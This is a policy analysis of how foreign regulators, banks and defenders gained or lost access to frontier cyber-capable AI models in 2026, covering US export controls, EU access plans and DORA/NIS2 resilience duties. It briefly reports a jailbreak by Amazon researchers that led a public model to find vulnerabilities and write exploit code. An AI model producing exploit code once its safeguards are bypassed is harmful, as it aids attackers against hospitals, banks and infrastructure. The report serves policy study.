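On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give AISI early access without defying Washington (story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, shortly before its launch, fits that report. But British law neither protected the institute's access in September nor restored it in October. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the arrangement as patronage that depends on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspect, of the American government. AISI's skill gives developers a reason to cooperate, because they learn from its results, but Britain has no claim to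 access if they stop.

Unlike Britain, the EU had a law that would soon let it demand models for evaluation, but it had few people to do the testing that Britain was staffed to do. For most of the summer, neither arrangement gave large European or British banks access to Mythos.

### What other defenders received

OpenAI took a different course from Anthropic. In May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, wrote to the Commission offering it a new cyber model. Schaefer identifies the model as ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber and reports that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, businesses and governments under a plan that included security briefings from OpenAI engineers. Osborne told Politico, which LaCasse cites, that the company had also begun contacting EU member states to help defend public institutions and utilities.

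The offer also suited OpenAI commercially, since Anthropic was being criticized in Brussels for refusing access. By September, ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it received Mythos 5. This gave European defenders a strong alternative for at least part of the time they waited for Anthropic. But the offer was voluntary, and a company that gives access to win goodwill can withdraw it when its priorities change.

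In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Techzine reports that the enlarged programme has about 200 members, including NATO and ENISA. A listed member may not have access yet, since ENISA was on the list for months before it could use the model. NATO may also have had to wait, or it may have got access faster because the United States is a member.

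Canepa reports that supervisors at the European Central Bank, who oversee the largest banks in the euro area, questioned banks about their preparations for the new models. They needed nobody's permission to do this. Supervisors can learn this way that a bank takes three months to install an urgent patch, but they cannot learn of a flaw that the bank does not know about. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also lacked the model for months, so being American did not guarantee access.

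### The terms that decide what access is worth

Anthropic and the Commission have not published their agreement on ENISA, and Techzine reports just one of its conditions, that the agency may use the model only for defence. The dispute over terms is still easy to understand, given what each side has to protect.

The talks dealt with secure premises first. New Glasswing members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they received the model, and the EU had to build its own safeguards before ENISA could begin. A developer will want to know who can log in, from which machines, and who reviews the records of what the model did. A breach at the agency could give an attacker a working account and notes on every weakness the agency had found.

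Which systems a team may test matters just as much. A bank can authorise a test of its own servers, but it needs a cloud provider's consent to test that company's machines, where much of the bank's business may run. ENISA can test even less on its own authority, because the hospitals, power grids and banks it helps to protect belong to others. It can examine open-source code or copies of systems that their owners supply. A promise of "defensive use" leaves unclear whether a team may build a working exploit, which it often has to do to prove that a flaw is serious. The terms should state whether the team may do so and whether it must work in an isolated copy.

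The developer wants to keep its model's behaviour and safeguards confidential, and the defender has to keep its own weaknesses confidential, including from the developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a bank that scans its source code sends that code abroad. When a supervisor takes part, a bank may hesitate to look hard for flaws if the supervisor can use each discovery against it, so the parties need to agree in advance who receives the results and for what purpose. If a flaw is in software that other companies use, the finder has to tell the software's maker before anyone else, or the warning will help attackers.

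ENISA's experience shows why the version matters. An agreement that names one model becomes less useful with every release, while a promise of "the latest version" may need new approval from the home government each time. Access also needs to last, because a bank changes its software every week and a single scan is out of date almost immediately. Permission that the developer can end overnight is a poor basis for a permanent security process. The June order ended access worldwide even though the customers had done nothing wrong. A foreign authority can ask for notice before access ends and for the right to keep its results and tools, but no contract with a developer can bind the American government.

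### The EU's planned blueprint

To address this case-by-case bargaining, the European Commission announced a "Blueprint for structured access" in its Action Plan of 7 July. The blueprint is guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. In the plan, the Commission accepts that safety may justify restrictions, but criticises developers for rarely explaining who gets access and by what process.

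Under the European Commission's plan, the Blueprint will set criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It will describe how to identify suitable organisations and what security they need. It will also propose a mechanism for developers to announce planned access programmes early and for organisations that already have a model to share what they learn. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee on 14 July that it would help choose trusted users.

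A common list of vetted organisations would save time. Anthropic would not have to investigate a Portuguese water company it had never heard of, and the company would not have to persuade three developers separately. But the whole Action Plan lacks legal force, as The Record points out, so a developer could accept the EU's list and still give access to only ten of the organisations on it. The US government could also object to the list itself.

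The Blueprint should also contain contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws a model, but the plan does not yet specify them. It separately considers paying for access, including through joint procurement by the Commission and member states. Buying together could get a better price and perhaps longer notice of changes, but it would not have helped in June, when the obstacle was an order from Washington that no payment could have lifted. A more dependable measure is probably the plan's recommendation that organisations start using models already available to them, including open-source ones that nobody can switch off from abroad.

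ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre also plan to build a secure platform on which operators can test AI in copies of real systems. Participants will supply their own model access keys and tools and pay their own costs, while ENISA will decide who may use the platform and combine the results. This will resolve some of the difficulties over premises and confidentiality. The platform will not provide access keys to operators who lack them, so it will be most useful to organisations that a developer has already accepted.

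The Commission set the last quarter of 2026 as the deadline for both projects. By early December it had not announced that the Blueprint was finished, and that year's access negotiations took place without it.

### Should access be wide or narrow?

The argument for wide access is that some software can be examined only by its owner, such as the old code a German savings bank uses to calculate interest. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, told Schaefer that the finance sector is highly connected and still relies on old software, so one failure could set off others. Timmers also objected that selective distribution creates a bottleneck, which gives whoever controls it power over other countries' security. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, demanded access for the EU "on equal terms".

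One argument for narrow access is that each new user gives thieves another way in. If, for illustration, each organisation with access had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and about 87 per cent with 200. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might be choosing the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. Law said AISI had a track record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The British security company Darktrace also defended the temporary restrictions on Mythos as a safety measure and denied that they were meant to shut Britain out (Koopman (2026), in *Darktrace*). The risk it describes is real, though Darktrace is not neutral, because it sells its own cyber defences.

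The severity of that risk depends on what leaks. If someone steals an account, the model still runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for odd behaviour and close the account. Stolen weights would be far worse, but a bank with an account does not hold the weights. Giving many organisations accounts therefore mostly adds risks that the developer can detect and stop, provided that it monitors well and the terms let it see enough of what users do.

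The case for withholding a model also weakens once comparable models are public. In April, Mythos Preview could do things that no public model could, so one misused account might have caused harm that was otherwise impossible. After OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale, keeping a comparable model from a vetted European bank gave much less protection. Vetted access may still be worth having, because the public version of a model has safeguards against attack work that can also hinder a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is real.

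There is little reason to treat all foreign applicants alike. An operator with its own critical code, a competent security team and a plan for repairs has a good claim to early access. A body that mainly wants to understand the threat can often manage with a briefing and test results. The 2026 process did not sort applicants this way. American subsidiaries in London had the model while larger British banks did not, for no obvious security reason.

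### What has access fixed?

Most published figures count the flaws that organisations have found. At the July hearing Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that Glasswing participants had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the programme's first month. White gives no figure for how many had been repaired. In April, less than 1 per cent of Mythos Preview's early finds had been patched. That share should have risen since, because maintainers need time to check a report, write a patch and release it, and users then need time to install it.

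Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired, and a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if it leaks. If a bank already has a year's backlog of patches, using a better model to find flaws will lengthen the backlog before it makes the bank safer. The European Commission concedes in its plan that AI is speeding up discovery more than repair, which favours attackers. It intends to launch a competition for AI systems that help security teams with repairs.

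The results for foreign authorities are even more limited. The Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it did not name any European system that the tests had made safer. Defenders have learned a great deal from AISI's tests about how fast the threat is growing, but those tests measure models on simulated networks and were never meant to fix a bank's systems. Large British banks had no access to Mythos for months, so they could not have used it to fix anything during that time.

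It is also unclear how much Mythos would have helped. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the hearing on 6 May that companies were already patching their own vulnerabilities successfully with less sophisticated models. He expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". A bank could check this by running Mythos and a freely available model on the same code, then counting the serious flaws that only Mythos found and the days the bank's staff took to repair them. A regulator could require both numbers before supporting the bank's next request.

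## What happens when the developer's home government decides who gets access?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that redirected most cybersecurity requests to an older model. Three days later the US government barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreigner, anywhere in the world, without a licence.

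### The order and its withdrawal

The US government's order to suspend access reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

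Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

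Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists two other explanations in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw a new round in the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

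On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and a source told Reuters (via Hiru News) that there were more than 100. The permission also covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model, but a French bank could not.

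Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to its international partners, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government about their access, and ENISA waited until September to get it.

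### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and detailed regulations. BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly used such letters to control semiconductor exports to particular customers in China. The June letter instead covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident.

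Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about that risk, but it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to control access by all foreigners.

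It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model running in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and the customer receives only an answer. BIS treated similar remote use of software as outside export controls in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June, and Congress would have little need for it if BIS already had that power.

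In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and the use of the model. Export law fits the weights best because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and not its ordinary customers. The answers might also qualify, since the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Working attack code could be such information. He finds it far from clear that merely using the model is an export.

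Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the argument about answers can support this order. The letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help someone develop. The government might reply that a foreign company could ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. But a programmer can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the regulations still do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

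Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. A week later Lutnick withdrew it, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He did not concede that the department had exceeded its powers, so it could send another such letter to Anthropic or a competitor.

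An earlier attempt to control models was narrower. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but did not cover open-weight models. Officials would normally have refused a licence to export controlled weights, with exceptions for some destinations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule could have stopped a developer from copying its best model to a server abroad, but not from running the model on a server at home for foreign customers.

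The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the control on weights formally remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with most of the rule. Many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, instead treat the May 2025 announcement as the end of the rule.

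### What arrangements apply now?

In early December the United States had neither the June licence requirement nor a specific export control on model weights. The November rule regulates remote access to advanced chips and servers rather than to models. It mainly concerns data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

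The review process for new models is voluntary on paper. An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to trusted partners. In the settlement over Fable, Anthropic promised early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

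HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the process can be after the government used export controls against a developer. OpenAI's conduct suggests that this doubt is justified. On the day of the second Commerce letter, OpenAI said it would release its new GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners because the administration had asked it to (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The September request to keep new models from AISI, which the White House later reversed, was just as informal. A company that has seen a competitor lose two products in one evening has good reason to agree to such requests.

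An informal process is harder for a foreign regulator to deal with than a licensing law. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, and a foreign government could ask for an exemption. The United States has published no rule on when a Portuguese bank may use the next Mythos-class model, so the bank's supervisor has to rely on what the developer and American officials say.

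### Washington's reasons and the objections to them

The American government had a serious reason to act quickly. A credible company had shown it a way past the safeguards on a very capable model already on public sale, and nobody yet knew how far the technique would work. The June letter said Chinese and Russian military intelligence might exploit the models. Blocking only users in those countries would have done little, because their intelligence services could open accounts elsewhere. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called export controls "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

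Later tests weakened the case for such a broad order. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If these findings are right, attackers could have used other models to get most of what the order denied them.

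The jailbreak does not explain the ban on Mythos 5 either. Fable's filters blocked public access to capabilities that vetted Glasswing partners already had, so officials learned nothing new about those partners from the jailbreak. Concern about which foreign organisations held Mythos 5 would explain the ban better, but Sacks and the official quoted by IAPP both pointed to Amazon's findings. The department could have required Anthropic to fix Fable and let vetted defenders keep Mythos 5 in the meantime.

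Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts objected for similar reasons and signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and said the prompts were questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She called the order an "own goal". Anthropic itself supports giving officials the power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair.

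Foreign governments worried more about what Washington might do next. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*), though Cohere stands to gain if customers turn away from American models. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts largely support him, since Americans lost the models too and Fable was back within three weeks. But a hospital that loses a security tool is just as exposed when nobody meant to harm it.

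### What the order changed for foreign regulators

A developer can promise foreign defenders only what its home government allows. Canada's government had obtained access to Mythos earlier in June, and within days Washington barred every foreigner from the newest version. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not fit, because Anthropic had neither broken its word nor suffered a technical failure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy. Customers who used the models through large cloud companies lost access at the same moment, because the order bound Anthropic. A bank that rents the model through a cloud company's data centre in its own country is therefore no better protected from such an order.

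The order also showed that a control meant to contain a dangerous capability can weaken defenses against it. Suppose a power company is halfway through using Mythos 5 to check the software that controls its grid. When access ends, the company has a list of possible flaws, has repaired some of them, and can no longer use the model to test the repairs. An attacker with stolen credentials or an open-weight model can carry on as before, so the longer such an order lasts, the more it harms defenders facing such attackers.

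When a developer offers access, a foreign regulator should therefore ask whether the home government has agreed to it and what the defenders will use if it ends.

### Can one government guarantee access to another?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier developer negotiate for continued access, as they do for supplies of energy and defence equipment. An agreement would set published criteria for any restriction, require consultation beforehand, exempt allied defenders, and provide a remedy if the supplying country broke its terms. In June, consultation might have let the two governments keep Mythos 5 running at a short list of hospitals and power companies while Anthropic repaired Fable.

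A country can negotiate better treatment, but it may have to make concessions, as the United Arab Emirates did. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its technology cooperation with China. On 14 July BIS published a rule that moved the country into a more favoured export group, which Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes as a significant easing. A published rule is more dependable than a promise from an official. But the June letter covered all foreigners whatever their country, so a guarantee would protect a country much more if it also limited such letters.

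Satellite navigation shows why even close allies may not trust a guarantee. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though a US ally, built its own system, Galileo. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its older GLONASS network, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think a guarantee would be even harder to trust for AI, because private companies own the models and owe duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

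The comparison is less helpful as a guide to what other countries should build. The task of a navigation system changes slowly, so Galileo can remain a good substitute for GPS for many years, and one phone can use both at once. A national AI model starts to fall behind as soon as its developers finish training it, so Europe would have to pay for a project like Galileo repeatedly to keep a frontier model of its own.

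### What a country can run for itself

Training frontier models costs too much for nearly every country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 specialised processors, the usual unit for frontier work in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars. They expect the largest single training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They recommend much cheaper alternatives.

| What a country can buy | Indicative cost | Main limit |
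|---|---|---|
| Computers at home to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The models available may be weaker than the frontier |
| An open-weight model adapted to national languages and needs | Under ten million dollars per model | Adaptation does not close the gap in general ability |
| Independent testing and people able to operate the models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled staff are scarce and may move abroad |
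| Legal control over data and the power to audit models in use | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions | It gives no access to a better model |

Woodward and Rogoyski drew these order-of-magnitude ranges from other evidence. The ranges are too rough for a ministry to use as a budget, but they do show the difference in scale. A country that spent $100 million on computers and $20 million a year on testing and staff would spend $200 million over five years, plus the cost of replacing ageing hardware. That $200 million is at most a fifteenth of the price of one frontier cluster.

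The protection the money buys depends on the task. A weaker model can sort security alerts, review ordinary code and help decide which patches to install first. It is a poorer substitute for Mythos 5 in finding unknown flaws, or in building exploits, where Kimi K3 lagged well behind. Catching up with today's best model gets somewhat easier over time, because better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching it in two years would take an eighth of the computing power, but attackers may have something better by then.

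An open-weight model protects a country from losing access only if the country has a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights they have obtained lawfully, because a hosting service can also stop supplying a model. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. A country would still have its stored copy after either decision, although the model would gradually become outdated.

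Storing a model's weights costs little compared with running them. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on linked groups of 64 or more specialised processors. A government that saved the weights but had no such machines would still depend on a foreign cloud company in an emergency. It should also practise switching to the saved model, since an operator may find that its security software works only with the model it has lost. The United States takes similar precautions. In a June memorandum, the president told national security agencies to adapt models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

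Small countries can pool their money for computing hardware and specialists that none of them could afford alone. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, and the UAE has financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Members of a shared centre need to agree in advance who gets to use it first, because a flaw in widely used software could leave them all needing the same machines in the same week.

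Sharing still leaves countries dependent on American hardware. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in an index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The November rule made the problem worse for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand by requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers and users headquartered in the United States. The easiest way for Brazil to equip a domestic fallback may therefore be to let an American company own it, which would leave the fallback within Washington's reach.

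## What can a regulator require of its own banks and infrastructure?

A regulator with no power over Anthropic or the US government can still give orders to a bank in its own country. The bank needs a local licence, and the regulator can inspect its offices and question its managers. A resilience mandate uses that power to require regulated firms to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption, whatever its source. The regulator makes and enforces the rule in its own country, so it doesn't need the effects doctrine.

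Such a mandate also protects against attackers whose model nobody can identify. A bank that can restore its payment system from a clean backup benefits equally whether the intruder used a stolen Mythos account, a downloaded open-weight model or no AI at all. The drawback is that the bank and its customers pay for the defense even though the developer creates part of the risk, and a regulator that cannot reach the developer cannot make it contribute.

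### Four duties under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Its duties apply to any threat to a firm's computer systems, so it does not need a rule specific to frontier models, and it has none. DORA also regulates technology suppliers, but it places four main kinds of duty on the financial firms.

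The first is risk management. A bank must know which systems it has, which of them its critical services depend on, and how it protects them. The board bears final responsibility. Detailed rules under the Act require the bank to scan the systems behind its critical functions for known flaws at least once a week, and to set deadlines for installing patches. Because the rules do not fix the number of days, a supervisor can tell a bank that a 30-day deadline was reasonable in 2025 but no longer is, without waiting for new legislation.

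A bank must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within another 72 hours, and a final one within a month after that. The supervisor can then warn other banks that run the same software. But the first bank has already been hit by then, and reporting a threat that has not yet caused an incident is voluntary.

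DORA also requires most firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The firms that matter most to the financial system must also undergo a simulated attack, normally every three years. Testers study how real criminals or state hackers work and then try to break into the firm's live systems in the same way. This can reveal weaknesses that a checklist misses, such as a forgotten server with an administrator's password on it. But models improve every few months, so a result can be out of date well before the next test. A bank that passed in 2025 faced testers without a Mythos-class model, so its result is weak evidence that it could withstand an attack in late 2026.

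The last duty is recovery. Banks must keep backups, set a target time for restoring each function, and rehearse their continuity plans at least once a year. When a bank restores data on its own systems, it must use machines separate from the source, so that an intruder in the main network cannot easily corrupt the copy too. This duty depends least on predicting the attack, because a bank can practise rebuilding its payment system without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

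### What European supervisors asked for in July

By late May, the European Central Bank (ECB) was telling the large banks it supervises to make technology fixes faster, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, asked the banks' chief executives for action plans by 31 October, with each bank's plan to include concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and dates (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*).

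Buch wanted banks to start with whatever is exposed to the internet, including software from suppliers and open-source components. They should prepare to install more patches more often, improve their monitoring for intruders, and check whether their technology suppliers can keep up. Over the longer term they should replace outdated systems, divide their networks into separate zones, and rehearse for fast attacks that use unknown flaws. The annex advises banks to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences. It also suggests they consider whether cyber risk should affect their lending policies. If banks did let it affect lending, a supervisor could indirectly influence companies outside finance, since a manufacturer with poor security might find it harder to borrow.

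The legal basis was DORA, which the ECB still considered adequate. The letter created no new law, but a bank could hardly treat it as optional, because the same supervisors inspect it and can follow up with formal measures.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning on the same day. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe" in June, according to ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) gives its reasoning. Researchers used to find serious flaws rarely enough that software makers could deal with them one at a time, usually with 90 days to produce a patch before the flaw became public. Banks then tested each patch before installing it, because a faulty update can itself stop payments.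 If AI finds many critical flaws at once, a bank may have to either stay open to attack while it tests the patches or skip the tests and risk causing its own outage.

If a bank's staff can test and install ten critical patches a week and software makers begin to release fifteen, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches about 65 after three months. Installing the most urgent patches first helps, but the backlog will keep growing unless the bank adds staff, automates more of the work or uses less software.

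The ESRB warned that if attacks succeeded at many institutions at once, no fully effective framework existed to contain the damage. It expects AI to help defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years. It also called for measures to give the EU adequate access to new models, and argued that access for only some institutions or countries would fragment the single market in finance. The ESRB cannot carry out these measures itself, so supervisors have to act on its warning using their own powers.

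The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) coordinate the national supervisors of banks, insurers and securities markets. They endorsed the warning on the day it appeared, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*, and issued a joint statement on 31 July. ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) sorts possible measures into prevention, detection and management, and says its annex of examples adds no requirements. According to the annex, banks could install patches on high-risk systems automatically, provided they can reverse a bad one, and should extend patching to their backup systems. They should also keep their own source code confidential, since a capable model can search leaked code for flaws. This is difficult for a bank that wants to scan its code with a model running on an American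 company's servers, because it would have to send the code to those servers.

### How prepared are the banks?

On 9 November the ECB told the euro area's finance ministers that it was still assessing the action plans, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). It planned to identify areas for improvement and share good practices with the industry. The plans show only what banks intend to do, so the more useful figures will come later, when supervisors can compare the promised dates with the repairs banks have made.

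The ECB's annual review of the banks it supervises, a separate exercise, gives some idea of what those plans have to fix. The results published in November found that the banks had enough capital, but 92 per cent of the 108 examined had weaknesses in digital security, in their handling of outside suppliers or in their IT controls, according to Finanza.com's *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026). *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. The 92 per cent figure counts a bank with one weak control the same as a bank with twenty, so it shows how common the problems are but little about how serious they are. Still, DORA had been in force for almost two years by then, and a legal duty had not been enough to produce sound systems.

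In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December that authorities were hearing calls from some people close to the problem for "quick and dirty" answers, and for action against large technology companies that patch poorly.

### Other supervisors, and hospitals under NIS2

Britain acted before the July documents appeared. On 15 May the finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and told firms to plan for and reduce the risk (text in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An industry group published detailed guidance for firms in June. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, warned repeatedly of the same danger, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires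 significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. The national cyber agencies of Singapore, Canada and Australia also published advice, which Buch recommended to European banks.

When Pape wrote at the end of May, American regulators had given banks no formal instructions about the threat, although several large American banks already had Mythos. Large European banks had received instructions but did not have the model.

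The standing rules behind these statements differ more than the statements themselves. Singapore's central bank requires banks to be able to restore each critical system within four hours. British rules require a firm to identify its important services, decide how long each could be down before customers or markets suffered intolerable harm, and show that it can stay within that limit. DORA is closer to the British approach, because the firm sets its own recovery targets and the supervisor can challenge them. A supervisor can easily check a fixed limit, but the limit will be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. A firm that chooses its own limit can fit it to the service, but it can also choose one that it already meets.

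Reporting deadlines vary widely too.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report of a serious incident |
|---|---|
| Singapore, central bank's technology risk notice | 1 hour after discovery |
| EU, DORA | 4 hours after classification as major, at most 24 hours after awareness |
| India, national cyber agency's directions | 6 hours after noticing |
| Canada, bank supervisor's advisory | 24 hours |
| EU, NIS2 directive | 24 hours after awareness, for an early warning |
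| Australia, prudential standard on information security | 72 hours after awareness |

A short reporting deadline helps other banks only if the authority passes the warning on quickly. Meeting it can also take up the time of engineers who are trying to stop the attack, so a first report should need only a few lines.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, extends similar duties to energy, transport, water, health and other sectors. The management of a large hospital, for example, must approve and oversee measures to control cyber risk, including incident handling, backups, supplier security and the repair of known flaws. After a significant incident, the hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. National authorities can inspect it and impose fines. For the most important categories of organisation, the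 maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though countries may treat public bodies differently.

NIS2 is still a weaker instrument for a hospital than DORA is for a bank. It does not require regular simulated attacks on live systems. As a directive, it takes effect through national laws, and many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Hospitals also have practical difficulties that banks mostly lack. A hospital often cannot patch a scanner until the manufacturer has approved the update, and it cannot switch the scanner off while patients are waiting. Separating such equipment from the rest of the network may be the only protection available in the short term.

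### A 30-day patch cycle against a three-hour exploit

A patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what flaw it fixes. Turning that knowledge into a usable attack once took experts days or weeks, and the ESRB estimates that frontier models can now do it in minutes or hours.

Defenders of WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's websites, had very little time to patch it in July 2026. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) describes a chain of flaws that let anyone take over a standard installation with one anonymous request. WordPress released an emergency patch on 17 July, and the security company Patchstack recorded the first real attempts to exploit the flaws about 90 minutes later. The repair had already been visible in WordPress's public code for an hour and a half before the release,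 so attackers needed at most three hours to start exploiting the flaws.

A hypothetical example can show how much difference a bank's own preparation makes at that speed. A bank runs flawed software on 600 systems, 60 of which face the internet. Its staff can test and patch 20 systems a day, so patching them all takes 30 days. Attackers have a working exploit three hours after the patch is released. From then on, each unpatched system facing the internet has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of a break-in, independently of the others.

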